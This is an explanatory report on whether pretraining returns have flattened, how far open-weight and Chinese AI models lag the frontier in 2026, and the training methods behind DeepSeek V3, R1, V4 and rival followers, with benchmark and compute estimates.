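# AI catch-up, commoditization and many rival developers when returns to pretraining flatten

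## What does it mean for pretraining returns to flatten, and have they?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Since about 2020, the companies that build the best models have improved them largely by using more computation in training, and a handful of companies can afford far more of it than everyone else. How long that advantage lasts depends on how much the extra computation improves the models. If each doubling of computation improves models less than the last, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips may still produce a model that is nearly as good. Many developers could then be close together at the *frontier*, meaning the most capable models publicly available at a given date.

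People who argue this way usually say that returns to *pretraining* have flattened. They mean different things by this, and the evidence supports some versions of the claim much better than others.

### How developers build a model

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and other data. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The model's *loss*, also called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, averaged over many tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate", where the relevant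 probability is the one the model gave to "chocolate" after the first three words. A lower loss is better: a loss of 0.90 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. *Post-training* turns it into a product. This includes further training on good examples and also *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. According to AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, OpenAI began applying reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems to its base models around 2023 or 2024. This produced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview,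 in September 2024.

Running a finished model is called *inference*. It also uses chips, whether the model works for a long time on one hard question or answers millions of easy ones. Most leading companies keep their models' parameters secret and sell access to the models. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it.

*Compute* here means the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The largest runs now exceed 10²⁶ operations. Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same loss with fewer operations, so researchers also use the term *effective compute*, which means the number of operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

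A *scaling law* is a formula that relates a model's loss to the compute used to train it. Developers fit one to the results of small training runs and use it to predict the loss of a large run before they pay for it. In the usual form, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss that training can still remove by about the same fraction, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

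### Three meanings of "flattening"

That last property, called *diminishing returns*, is the mildest meaning of "flattening." It has been part of scaling laws from the beginning, so a developer who observes it has learned nothing new.

A stronger claim is that there has been a *shortfall*, meaning that large runs have done worse than the fitted curve implied. That would suggest something had gone wrong, perhaps because developers had run out of good text to train on. Journalists generally mean this when they write that AI has hit a wall.

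The remaining sense is economic. A large pretraining run may reach the loss its developer predicted and still be a bad investment, because the same chips would have produced more value in post-training, in experiments or in serving customers. This *uneconomic scaling* can come and go as the alternatives get better or worse, even if the scaling curve stays the same.

Arguments about a crowded frontier rely on different senses of "flatten." The arithmetic that brings a developer with less compute close to the leader requires only diminishing returns, so a successful new large run does not refute it. The claim that leaders are stuck and followers can catch up just by waiting requires a shortfall. Predictions about whether leaders will stop enlarging their training runs, whether they will switch their chips to inference, and whether customers will pay extra for a slightly better model mostly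 depend on uneconomic scaling. Arguments about export controls depend on both diminishing returns and uneconomic scaling, since chips are used for both training and inference. The spread of dangerous abilities is a harder case because it depends on how many months a follower takes to reach a fixed level of skill, and diminishing returns alone do not shorten that time.

### The disappointments of 2024 and 2025

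In the autumn of 2024, the press reported that AI companies were no longer getting enough improvement from ever larger pretraining runs. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm this. It was OpenAI's largest pretrained model up to then, but many people found it underwhelming. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from its rival Anthropic. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas earlier generations had each used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before.

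Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model because post-training had begun to offer high returns. This explanation does not require returns to pretraining to have flattened. Until late 2024, most developers had spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New reasoning methods then made post-training more effective, and Epoch roughly estimates that they let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and keep the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, the pretraining needed for a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million.

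OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size. Epoch argues that this would have required more experiments, post-training data and time than OpenAI had, with Anthropic ahead of it in coding. OpenAI was also short of chips. By You's estimate, it had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the next step in the old progression, would have tied up around half of them for three months. The company needed those chips to serve customers and test new training methods.

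Meanwhile, OpenAI's total spending on research went up. Epoch estimated the company's compute budget for research and development, which includes experiments as well as final training runs, at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. These estimates rely on press reports of the company's projections, but the increase is not in much doubt. OpenAI still valued compute but had found a better use for it than pretraining, which is a fairly clear case of uneconomic scaling.

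Other companies' large runs fit this account less well. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times the training compute of GPT-4 and did not clearly beat competitors' best models. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the largest training run on public record, at about 5×10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI, and it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Both results could mean that the extra compute helped less than expected. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, quoted in Transformer, thought instead that xAI had tried to "brute force" a result without the algorithmic improvements its competitors were paying for. Comparisons between companies cannot separate these two explanations, because the companies use different methods. Separating them requires a series of models from a single developer, with the loss of each.

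### What the loss figures show

Google made the first strong public claim that pretraining was still producing gains. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, credited better pretraining and better post-training, and wrote that the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen. He made the claim as a company executive at a product launch, and gave no figures for loss or compute.

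On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI measured them all on the same data, which it had taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Later models have gone below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. For METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

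Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart model by model and finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from post-training. The sceptics of 2024 were right that pretraining at OpenAI had nearly stalled. But the company was training base models not much larger than GPT-4 at the time, so the stall is weak evidence of what a larger run would have achieved.

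GPT-4.5 was the larger run, and its loss did fall. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to OpenAI on 4 December with his own company's loss curve, which also declines over time, and with a warning that loss misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. To make the point he set OpenAI's losses beside an index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the numbers:

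| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 scored ten points above GPT-4o, so better pretraining did improve capability. Reinforcement learning added 22 points in o3, whose base model had almost the same loss as GPT-4o. The comparison is crude because the models differ in other ways too, but it fits Epoch's explanation well. GPT-4.5 appears to have improved on its predecessors, but by less than a cheaper method did. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its loss exactly matched the company's scaling-law prediction.

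### Better pretraining or more of it?

Some doubts concern the measurement itself. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely, but he says the chart may not correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens, which alters the average loss per token. The test data are also all code, so a developer could lower this loss by training on more code without improving as much elsewhere. But none of these problems would easily explain a sevenfold acceleration that begins in 2026, long after the token change, and coincides with plainly more capable models.

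A more serious limitation is that the chart plots loss against time, while measuring returns to compute requires plotting loss against compute. Raschka takes the chart as proof that pretraining has not plateaued, but says he would still love to see it redrawn that way. The floor, meaning the loss that no amount of training could remove, is also unknown, as *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out. The points on the chart are therefore compatible with quite different scaling laws. If the floor were 0.5, a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would remove about a third of the removable loss, but if it were 0.7, the same fall would remove more than two thirds.

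Company disclosures about compute suggest that size explains only part of the recent gains. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some far fewer, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to that post names Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's largest and strongest line, as the most likely exceptions. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are one model with different safeguards, and Anthropic describes its training data only in general terms. Outsiders guess that the first Mythos model took about 10²⁷ operations,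 but they infer this from Anthropic's overall supply of chips.

Data may matter more than algorithms in the narrow sense. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published training recipe and one public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer datasets cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than the runs at issue here, and the ratio could well be different at that larger scale.

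Training compute is still growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown five times a year since 2020, and that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. This trend tracks the largest runs, which do not always produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 appeared, most of the leading models used less than three times its compute. Epoch expected that gap to close once post-training had become expensive too, and predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's loss figures are what one would expect if that had happened, but also if efficiency had improved greatly at constant size.

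### Where the premise stands in December 2026

Pretraining still has diminishing returns, as it always has, and nothing published in 2026 contradicts this, but there is no good public evidence of a shortfall. Some still argue that scaling is reaching its limits. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Stanford AI100 report* that a Stanford study reached this conclusion in November 2026. The study came out twelve days before OpenAI released figures that are hard to reconcile with pretraining having stalled. OpenAI's scaling could fairly be described as uneconomic from late 2024 to late 2025, but not in the year since, when its pretraining improved faster than at any earlier point in the company's published record.

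It is still unclear how much of that improvement came from additional compute and how much from better data and methods. A follower with few chips may be able to copy the data and methods but cannot match the compute.

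## How far behind the frontier are its followers?

A *follower* is a developer whose best model is behind the frontier, usually because the developer has less compute. Estimates from 2026 put the leading Chinese and open-weight models from six weeks to eight months behind. Much of that spread comes from differences in how people measure the gap.

The *quality gap* is the difference between the leader's and the follower's scores on the same date. The *lag* is the time since the frontier first reached the follower's current score. The gap can widen while the lag stays the same. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on 17 June 2026, using an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released the week before, scored 60. Its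 release widened the quality gap by several points without changing the lag.

### Looking back and looking forward

A lag defined this way is backward-looking: it measures how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. A forward lag is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) estimated both for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. K3 scored between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex from 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro from 5 March, so its backward lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. For the forward estimate, scaling01 extended the trend line of Chinese models to the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April. The line was projected to reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after the launch,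 with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months.

Both kinds of estimate jump because developers release models at intervals. A follower's lag grows by one day every day until it releases a new model, and then drops. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its parameters became public on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though neither it nor the model it had matched had changed. Fitting smooth trend lines to both groups of models removes the jumps and gives K3 a lag of 6.1 months, but it would also hide a real break in the trend.

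The backward lag on release day also makes followers look closer to the frontier than any other available figure does. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind because it had matched Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. The same release also passed the older Fable 5, which had been public since 9 June, so anyone waiting for an open-weight equivalent of Fable 5 could have waited up to 148 days.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

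A single test cannot track the frontier for long, because the best models soon score close to 100%. Epoch AI therefore combines results from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from item response theory, a way of comparing students who have sat different exams. As scaling01 explains, each model gets one number for its capability, and each test gets two numbers, the capability at which a model would score 50% and a slope that describes how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch chooses the numbers that best reproduce all the observed scores, so a model doesn't need to have taken every test.

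On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been an average of 3.5 months behind closed ones since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average quality gap was 7 points. The gap closed for a while in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B scored level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but OpenAI's first reasoning models reopened it that September.

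Epoch's researchers repeated the comparison for the first five months of 2026 and found a lag of four months and a quality gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening. The evidence for a widening is weak because four months is well inside the earlier interval and the methods differ. The October figure averages only over score levels that open-weight models had already reached, while the May figure averages over days.

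Both figures also depend on a lenient rule for ties. In the May analysis, an open-weight model counted as level with an older frontier model if it came out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test results. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose from four months to six. Six months fits the 8-point quality gap better, because the frontier rises 14 points a year and so takes about seven months to gain 8 points.

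Converting a quality gap into months depends on how fast the frontier is improving, and that speed has changed. According to Epoch AI, the frontier began improving 90% faster in April 2024. At the earlier pace, a gap of 8 points would have meant a lag of more than a year. A follower's lag, measured in months, can therefore shrink while its quality gap stays the same.

Epoch also found that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

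### Three verdicts on DeepSeek V4

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company estimated that the model trailed the frontier by 3 to 6 months. It based this estimate on standard reasoning tests, where V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from early 2026.

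A week later the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. CAISI also concluded that the full set of results DeepSeek chose to publish would put the model only about two months behind.

CAISI ran nine tests in five fields, including two that DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on. One was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The other was PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The table gives seven of the nine results, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for comparison.

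| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 81% |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 71% |

V4 Pro nearly ties GPT-5.5 on the well-known tests of mathematics and science, but solves roughly half as many tasks on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking test.

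To combine the results, CAISI used a simpler method related to Epoch's. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI then rescaled capability so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 12. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

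CAISI committed to its tests before it had the results, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely. But the estimated lag depends heavily on how CAISI weights the tests. It counts each of five fields equally, which gives half the total weight to the three tests, out of nine, on which V4 Pro does worst. Someone who cared mainly about mathematics and science could weight the same results differently and find a much shorter lag.

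### Votes and newer models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, is the most optimistic about followers. It states that the performance gap between the United States and China "has effectively closed." Its evidence comes from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer and the votes are turned into chess-style ratings. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points, the best Chinese model 1,464 and the best open-weight model 1,454.

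Stanford expresses these leads as 2.7% and 3.4%, but percentages of these ratings mean very little, because only differences between ratings affect the predicted votes. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentages without changing the predictions. By the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time, which is a small margin. But voters can only reward a difference they notice, and two models of quite different ability may both answer an ordinary question well. Stanford also warns that high Arena ratings may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

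The most recent figures are Raschka's, from 3 December 2026. He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time, and counted the days back to the first public closed model that matched each open-weight one. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Earlier open-weight models had similar lags at release: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3. The lags show no clear trend.

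### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of tests makes the largest difference to estimates of the gap, moving V4 Pro from two months behind to eight. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the main Artificial Analysis index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Short coding problems and tasks for AI agents make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese developers are strong in both. K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

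Part of this difference probably comes from training aimed at benchmarks. A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble a public test and raise its score without improving it as much elsewhere. All developers have a reason to do this, but Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for public ones. Public tests therefore probably understate the lag, perhaps by several months.

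The measured gap depends less than it used to on who counts as a follower. Epoch's long-run average lag is twice as long for Chinese models as for open-weight ones, partly because the best open-weight model in mid-2024 was American and partly because Epoch's two comparisons treat ties differently. Since mid-2024, Chinese companies have produced most of the leading open-weight models, so the two groups now largely overlap, though the top Chinese model in Stanford's comparison was not open-weight. Closed American followers can be closer to the frontier than either group. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI in April 2026, 2.6 points below the month-old GPT-5.4 Pro.

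Slow testing has the opposite effect, making a follower look worse than it is until its scores arrive. Epoch can rate a model only after enough people have tested it, and both of its open-weight analyses lacked ratings for some recent models, including V4 Pro in May 2026.

All these comparisons use public models, and the leading companies have better ones in-house. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to the safety document published with it. The public first got a model of about that strength three and a half months later, when Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, although scaling01 cautions that the February version may have differed from the final one. Followers have unreleased models too, so the lag between laboratories is the public lag plus the leader's delay minus the follower's. American companies generally test for longer before release,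 which scaling01 guesses could add a month to the lag. This correction is irrelevant to what the public can use, but it could add anywhere from a few weeks to about three months to the lag when the question is which company or country will first reach a given ability.

Most of these corrections increase the estimated lag. For the best open-weight models in the first half of 2026, six to eight months seems a better estimate than Epoch's headline figure of four. It fits Epoch's stricter rule, CAISI's result, and the lag of about seven months that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Estimates for cyber skills range from four to seven months. K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the lag since then, but the only figure for it comes from an Artificial Analysis index on which K3's lag was one to two months shorter than on the ECI. If the same difference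 applies to K3.1 Pro, it was closer to four months behind at release than to two.

### Crowded scores, distinct strengths

A lag describes one follower at a time, so it doesn't show how many developers are close to the leader. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studies this wider field using Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 for 422 models from 59 organisations. The ratings cover eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

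Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, over the twentieth by 61%, and over the fiftieth by 66%. Some narrowing would happen even if no follower got faster, since a company can fill several places with versions of one model. But the number of separate developers within 100 points of the leader also grew by a factor of 2.4. This crowding is compatible with a steady lag of several months, because more developers can follow at the same distance.

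Raman and colleagues then asked whether the models were also becoming alike. They took each developer's best model and subtracted its overall strength and the average difficulty of each category, which left a profile of relative strengths and weaknesses. If all developers were converging on one kind of model, these profiles would be more alike than chance would produce. Their average similarity was −0.048, almost the same as the −0.051 the researchers found when they shuffled the developers at random. Some developers' profiles did resemble each other. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were relatively strong at following instructions. The profiles became less pronounced in later quarters, so the differences may be fading.

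Developers also improve most in the categories where they are furthest behind. Across 106 cases in which a developer replaced its top model, trailing the best rival by 10 more points in a category went with 4.8 points more improvement there. Chance explains part of this, because a model with an unluckily low rating will tend to be followed by one with a higher rating. By an estimate from separate voting data, this effect accounts for about 1 of the 4.8 points.

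Customers have also spread out across developers. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, the effective number of developers in use grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure gives more weight to developers with larger shares. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader handled 70% of the traffic.

In the paper's mathematical model, diminishing returns to investment and pressure to fix weaknesses eventually close every gap. The ratings are consistent with that model but do not test it, and the researchers do not claim to know what caused the crowding. Arena's ratings also have the weakness noted above. If voters become less able to tell good answers apart, the scores will bunch together even when the models' abilities on hard tasks do not.

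## How did DeepSeek and later followers catch up?

DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. R1 came out four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model and matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, apparently with about a tenth of the training compute. DeepSeek also published its methods in unusual detail, which makes R1 the best-documented case of a follower catching up.

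### How V3 saved compute

A language model uses earlier text through a mechanism called attention. In each layer, every token has a *key*, which determines how relevant it is to later tokens, and a *value*, which holds the information passed on to them. The software stores both to avoid recomputing them for each new token. V3 has 128 attention heads, which are copies of this mechanism running in parallel, and each head's key and value contain 128 numbers each. Standard attention would therefore store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

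V3 uses *multi-head latent attention* instead. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model stores 576 numbers per token in each layer: a compressed list of 512, from which it can rebuild the keys and values for all 128 heads, and 64 for the token's position. This is 57 times less data than standard attention stores. Across V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, a 128,000-token document would take up about 9 gigabytes instead of 512. The saving mainly matters when the model is running, because each chip can serve more users. It also helps in reinforcement learning, where the model has to write huge numbers of long answers.

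The largest saving in training came from *mixture-of-experts* layers. Most of a model's parameters are in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. DeepSeek split nearly every one of these layers into 256 small networks, called experts, plus one that is always active. For each token, a router scores the 256 experts and picks the eight with the highest scores. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token.

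A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses 11 times as many parameters per token. In DeepSeek's tests, the two base models predicted a general sample of text almost equally well, but V3 was better at mathematics and code.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router may keep choosing the same few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained and their chips idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustment to each expert's routing score, lowering it when the expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was underused. In a trial with a 229-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 40% to 46%.

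With *multi-token prediction*, V3 also learns to predict the token after the next one, so it learns more from each passage of text. In another trial at the same scale, this raised the HumanEval score from 45% to 54%, although a general-knowledge score fell slightly. Whether the technique saves training compute is less clear. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that the extra predictions slow training, which DeepSeek's comparison doesn't account for. The technique more clearly helps when running the model. V3 can draft two tokens at a time, and the second is acceptable 85–90% of the time, so the model writes 1.8 times as fast.

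DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Its Nvidia H800 chips add up 8-bit products imprecisely, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so DeepSeek moved the running totals into 32-bit numbers after every 128 products. In trial runs, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

### How reinforcement learning turned V3 into R1

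DeepSeek began with an experimental model called R1-Zero, which it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It applied reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, without showing it any examples of human reasoning. For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers, and software checked each final answer against the known solution or ran the code against tests. DeepSeek then calculated an *advantage* for each answer:

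advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, within limits on how far each update can change the model. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to estimate how good each answer is. DeepSeek's method uses the group average instead, which saves memory and compute.

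If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a base model that is already right some of the time. DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which made no meaningful progress on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. With V3's base model, the AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "verify" became five to seven times as common.

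R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base model on a few thousand readable solutions and applied reinforcement learning again. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and fine-tuned the original V3 base model on the combined set. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

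These extra stages made R1 a better assistant but hardly changed its performance in mathematics. DeepSeek had caught up most fully in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for o1, and was nearly level with o1 in competitive programming. It was behind on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and far behind on short factual questions (30% to 47%).

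### What the $5.6 million covers

The widely quoted cost of about $5.6 million is for V3 alone. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining accounts for $5.33 million, training on longer documents for $0.24 million, and post-training for $0.01 million.

DeepSeek states that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Because it is a rental estimate, it also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the 2,048 chips. R1 took another 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, which also excludes preliminary experiments. V3's post-training used solutions from an internal version of R1, and the 5,000 chip-hours listed for post-training are far too few to include training that model.

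Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took between 10% and 23% of research compute spending at three other developers. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the final runs for V3 and R1 would imply research compute worth roughly $26 million to $61 million.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training took 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The R1 figure is fairly reliable because DeepSeek disclosed V3's size and training data, and the rule of thumb above gives nearly the same result. Epoch makes clear that the o1 figure is a guess, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training added relatively little compute. The true difference could therefore be far from tenfold, and these figures cover final training runs rather than research budgets.

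### DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes in April 2026 and kept the mixture-of-experts design and multi-token prediction. The last column of the table uses the same rule of thumb as before.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Pretraining operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
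| V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

V4 Pro used about three times as much pretraining compute as V3, which came out 16 months earlier. Epoch estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, a rate at which the largest runs would have grown more than eightfold in that time. V4 Flash used less compute than V3, yet its base model beat the later V3.2 base model on most of DeepSeek's tests. Better data and methods must account for much of that improvement.

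*DeepSeek-V4* devotes most space to attention, which requires a lot of computation and storage for long texts. V4 merges the stored entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers merge entries moderately and then use only the most relevant ones, while others merge them much more heavily and use all the results. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2 and a tenth of the storage. This makes long reasoning and long AI agent tasks cheaper to run.

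DeepSeek also credits Muon, a training algorithm that helps models learn faster, and wider connections between layers. Earlier versions of these connections often made training unstable, so DeepSeek constrained them to stop signals from growing as they pass from layer to layer. In post-training, it made separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks. It then had one general model write its own answers and trained it to match the probabilities the specialists gave to each token.

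Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight follower in mid-2026, relied more visibly on size. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as R1. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek, did not price its model as a cheap substitute for the leaders' products.

*Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists Epoch Capabilities Index scores for many of these models. K3 scored 157.4, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 155.6 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 154.9. The original V4 Pro scored 149.1, and a later version labelled 0813, presumably from 13 August, scored 155.3. That is a gain of six points in under four months, while the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year. DeepSeek kept the V4 Pro name, so the gain probably came from more post-training rather than a new pretraining run.

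### Inventing methods and copying them

Many followers have far less compute than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. A developer in that position can invent better methods faster than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of their models. Epoch judges each route by whether it helps the developer with less compute more than it helps the leaders, since a method that helps both equally leaves the gap between them unchanged.

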